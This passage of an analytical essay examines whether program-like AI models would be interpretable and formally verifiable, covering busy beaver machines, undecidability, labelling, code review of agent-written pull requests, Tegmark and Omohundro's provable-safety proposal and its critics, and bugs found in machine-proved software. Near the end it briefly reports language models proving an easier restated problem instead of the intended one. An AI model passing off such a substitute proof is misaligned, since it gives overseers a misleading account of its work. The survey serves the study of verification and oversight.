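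Google's engineers preferred the scheduling formula to a network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because the formula performed better and partly because it was easier to understand, debug and predict. Readable code also helped researchers improve on FunSearch's results for a problem related to cap sets. They noticed that a program it had found treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, then found better sets by searching only among those with that symmetry.

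## Would a program-like model be readable?

Google's engineers could read AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula because it fits on one line and uses quantities they already understood. A learned program may have neither advantage. Even a short program can be baffling, and one with clear steps can have millions of variables that nobody has named.

### Short programs that are hard to read

In the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, players look for the small program that runs longest before it stops. The programs are Turing machines that start on a tape full of zeros. Among machines with five states and two symbols, the winner has these ten rules:

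| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | write 1, go right, halt | write 0, go left, state A |

Picking this machine out of the 17 trillion possible ones takes 44 bits, whereas the text of the parity loop takes 312. The machine halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nothing in its table suggests that number, or even that it halts.

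The behaviour is easier to describe if one looks only at the moments when the machine is in state A on the 0 just left of an unbroken block of n ones, with zeros everywhere else:

- If n = 3k, the next such block has 5k + 6 ones.
- If n = 3k + 1, the next such block has 5k + 9 ones.
- If n = 3k + 2, the machine soon halts.

Starting from 0, the block grows to 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. These fifteen numbers summarise 47 million steps, but somebody had to discover this description. Even with it, the obvious way to learn whether the machine halts is to work through the numbers.

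Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989, but proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting took until 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. Machines that never halt made it difficult, because watching a machine run can't show that it will run forever. The project examined 181,385,789 machines in Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. General methods settled all but 13. The proof for one of these is almost 7,000 lines long. Another falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

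The shortest program for a given output is unlikely to be the most readable, because it contains almost no redundancy. If a compressor could shorten it much further, the compressed version plus a decompressor would be a shorter program for the same output. Shortening a program helps a reader at first, as when 713 lines for reversing a string shrink to three. But shortening it as far as possible also removes descriptive names, comments and regular layout, which are redundant but which the reader relies on.

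### Loops and undecidability

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable, like the halting problem. No general method can tell, for example, whether a program ever outputs 0. Such questions can be hard to answer even for programs that people understand. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. The procedure is easy to understand, but to know whether the machine halts, someone would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

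In principle, one can check a circuit by trying every possible input. For 100 input bits, that would take 40 trillion years at a billion cases per second, so this is often impractical. Solvers that reason about the gates can sometimes avoid most of the cases.

Loops make verification harder in the worst case, but they can make it much easier. To prove the parity loop correct, we show that p always equals the parity of the bits processed so far. This is true at the start, when p is 0 and no bits have been processed, and each pass through the loop keeps it true. Checking these two facts proves the loop correct for inputs of every length.

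Undecidability also means only that no single method works for all programs, and a designer can restrict which programs the search accepts. The search could keep only programs that come with a proof of the property in question, or use a language in which every loop has a limit fixed before it starts. Every program in such a language halts, though other questions about the program may still be undecidable. The restriction also excludes some programs, possibly including the shortest one that fits the data.

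### What a label establishes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic models look readable mainly because of their labels. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on the labels, so with different ones the same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, the model would look about as opaque as a neural network.

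For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. A node called "tree" may not track trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem as checking whether a unit in a network does. He sees an advantage in networks, because nobody is tempted to think they understand a unit that has no label.

Labels can mislead in ordinary code too:

```
def is_prime(n):
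    return pow(2, n, n) == 2
```

The name is wrong, since the function also returns true for 341, which is not prime. But a reader who knows what a prime is can find the mistake, because the second line shows what the function computes and "prime" has an exact definition. If the function were called `is_tree` and took a photograph as input, the reader would have no such definition to check it against. Wentworth's argument is therefore strong for variables that refer to the physical world and weak for those that refer to other parts of the program or to mathematics.

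One commenter thought his title too strong because a symbolic model may need far fewer unlabelled parts than a network for the same task. A model with 5 unlabelled parts is plainly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but the difference hardly matters if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion.

Another commenter, who works on probabilistic programming, pointed to large symbolic models that are both useful and understandable: the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator. No one person understands the whole of such a program, but teams maintain it in parts. Someone can correct how a game engine handles collisions without knowing how it draws shadows.

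These examples show that a model need not be tiny to be readable. However, people designed these programs in parts, chose the names and kept the connections between parts simple so that colleagues could work on them. A search that rewards only accuracy doesn't select for any of this. A learned model of the whole world would also have to include everything from the usual colour of tyres to hints for solving a mathematical problem, so it would have too many variables for people to name by hand. Language models could propose names, but someone would have to test them. For most of the weights they examined in sparse networks, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no description that passed such a test.

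### People and models as reviewers

Software developers already have to understand large amounts of code that no person wrote. They usually review it as pull requests, which are proposed changes that need approval. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Haoming Huang, 2026) compared pull requests from AI agents with those from people. The agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code, so their contributions were more redundant. Yet reviewers' comments on them were more neutral or positive in tone than comments on human contributions. The paper concludes that the code looks plausible on the surface, which hides the redundancy. Tone is an indirect measure of scrutiny, but the finding on reuse is directly relevant to readability, because a person who corrects one of five copies of a rule may not know about the other four.

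*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) is an eye-tracking study of reviewers reading human-written Python code from before October 2021. Some passages were falsely labeled as written by a language model. According to the title, reviewers gave those passages the same scrutiny but more time. This suggests reviewers don't simply approve code without checking it when they believe a model wrote it. The study doesn't show how many errors they would find in code that a model actually wrote.

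Reviewers of source code can at least notice signs of error that a matrix of weights doesn't contain. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites an analysis of faulty programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The programs contained names that indicated an incorrect algorithm, duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions.

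Language models can also review code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites research in which automated reviewers handled simple changes more reliably than changes that required an understanding of the wider program. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that language models are still limited in reasoning about complex code. Coding models have improved quickly since that research, so the limits may have moved. But a large learned program would pose the difficulty the first paper describes, because a reviewer would have to understand many parts together.

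### Knowledge that does not compress

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) raises a more basic doubt, that many tasks may have no compact program. A person can play tic-tac-toe without losing by following three rules, even though there are 255,168 possible games. For Go, nobody has found a short set of rules for judging a position. The long history of Go manuals suggests that any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would improve play.

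Object recognition is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. None of this follows from a general principle, and people know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. A system that performs as well as people must get this information from the world and store it. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the network's architecture, learning rule and training objective, which are compact. They accept that someone may still find a way to understand trained networks.

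Go is hard to compress only if the program must also be fast. A short program can play Go perfectly by trying every possible continuation, but it would never finish. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go purely by playing against itself, has another kind of short description, because its training code and the random numbers used in training are in principle a short program that outputs the finished network. Reading that code explains how the network was produced but not why it ranks one move above another.

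With balloons there is no such escape, because a program has to store the facts, like the entries in Zaremba's dictionary. The same holds for most of what a language model knows. The rule for answering "What is the capital of France?" takes one line:

```
return capital[country]
```

The table `capital` has about 200 rows. Suppose a model stores 100 million facts of all kinds at 100 bits each. A table of these facts would take up 1.25 gigabytes, or two million printed pages at 50 facts per page, and no programming language would shorten it much. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark predicts that most of the trillion or so weights in a large language model will turn out to store facts, and that researchers will learn to separate them from a much smaller set of algorithms.

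Length alone doesn't make such a table unreadable, so Lillicrap and Kording's argument goes too far. Even if a table runs to two million pages, too many for anyone to read, a person can still look up France and correct the entry. A hybrid of readable code and learned tables could therefore be a real improvement.

However, an ordinary network is already a hybrid of this kind. Fewer than 100 lines of code define it, and its weights are the table. Splitting a model into code and tables helps only if a person can understand each entry by itself and no entry can change which steps the program carries out. The row for France meets both conditions. An entry that the code runs as an instruction fails the second, because much of the program is then in the table. Shaw and colleagues, for example, stored an arbitrary program in the embeddings of a fixed transformer.

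Much of a language model's knowledge may also fail the first condition. For example, whether a sentence sounds rude depends on many weak tendencies, none of which makes sense as a separate row. If much of the knowledge is like this, the hybrid would have three parts: code that people can read, facts that they can look up, and numerical tables that they can only test. A proof about the code could establish that the program never reveals a private row, whatever the tables contain, but not that the rows are true.

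### What a proof about extracted code would require

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want proof to take the place of reading. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that neural networks are powerful because gradients make them easy to train, not because they are opaque. Once a network has learned an algorithm, conventional software could carry it out. They divide the work into four steps:

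1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge, which machine learning often does better than people.
2. Write a specification, a formal statement of what the code must do.
3. Produce code that meets the specification, either by having a language model write it or by extracting it from a trained network.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

People would control the second step, with help from AI, and leave most of the rest to machines. They wouldn't need to understand the code or the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. One proof checker is about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark gives a small example, the addition program that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network.

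Addition has an unusually clear specification: the output must be a valid string of bits, and the number it represents must equal the sum of the two inputs. Specifications for even simple tasks can have gaps. For example, if a sorting program is only required to produce output in ascending order, one that always returns an empty list meets the specification. For some tasks there is no formal specification at all. Nobody has a formal definition of a photograph of a cat, and a definition in terms of pixels would already be a program for recognizing one.

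A guarantee about events outside the computer also requires a model of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for machines that synthesise DNA only if they have a proof that the product is safe, and for drones that can't fly without a proof of safety. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that the necessary models don't exist. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the *Perseverance* rover on Mars, which ruled out certain bugs in the code but guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. Software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, according to one analysis that Dickson cites.

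In his view, predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect model, starting the simulation would require detailed measurements of the body, and someone would have to check that the actual machine is the one the proof describes.

A commenter replied that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Tegmark and Omohundro make. They also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. This is much more realistic because the machine could check each order against a list, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. In a reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. He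 still favours the approach because he expects more powerful adversaries and AI systems much better at mathematics. But better mathematics mainly helps find proofs, and Dickson's objections concern the specification and the model of the world.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right in principle for a machine with finitely many states, because one could check every state. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 states, so a property can be true and still have no proof short enough to find.

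The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace other work on AI safety, partly because such software couldn't compete with generally capable AI. Whether that is true depends partly on how much of a network's ability people can turn into code. So far, they have done this for only fragments of what large language models can do.

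### How far machine-written proofs reach

Progress on the third and fourth steps has been fast. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checkable proof. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages between attempts. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three languages for verified programs. Newer models would presumably do better. On an older test that supplied the code and asked only for the proof, the success rate had risen from 68 per cent for the best model of June 2024 to 89 per cent for a single model, or 96 per cent for several combined. However, most of the programs were under 100 lines long, and the models succeeded less often as solutions got longer.

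The specifications were less reliable than the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications distorted by an earlier translation between languages. In these cases, the proofs were valid but for a different task from the intended one. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns of a related failure in mathematics, where a language model restates a problem in an easier form and proves that instead.

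Even so, specifications can catch errors that tests miss. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes real bugs where a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the fixed version but the project's own tests do not. It also describes tasks where code passes the tests but no proof can be completed within the available budget.

Companies already use verified code for small, critical components. According to the project behind the Lean proof language (Lean, 2026), Amazon uses a verified program called SampCert to add the random noise that protects people's privacy in shared data. Its proof is more than 12,000 lines long. Users still have to trust the tool that turns the verified program into the deployed one, because the proof doesn't cover that tool.

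Errors in such uncovered parts occur in practice. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program with a complete correctness proof. AI agents had produced the proof (sambowne and Spindler, 2026, *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*). The tester used Claude and a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, and found two bugs after 105 million runs. One could make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out (jmason.ie, 2026). The other was a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which the proof assumes to be correct.

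Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) makes a more serious accusation against libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptographic library. It alleges two errors in the mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation calls complete. Cryspen had said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, and the two companies are in open dispute, so the allegations need independent confirmation. The lean-zip tests, at least, found no error in anything the proof covered.
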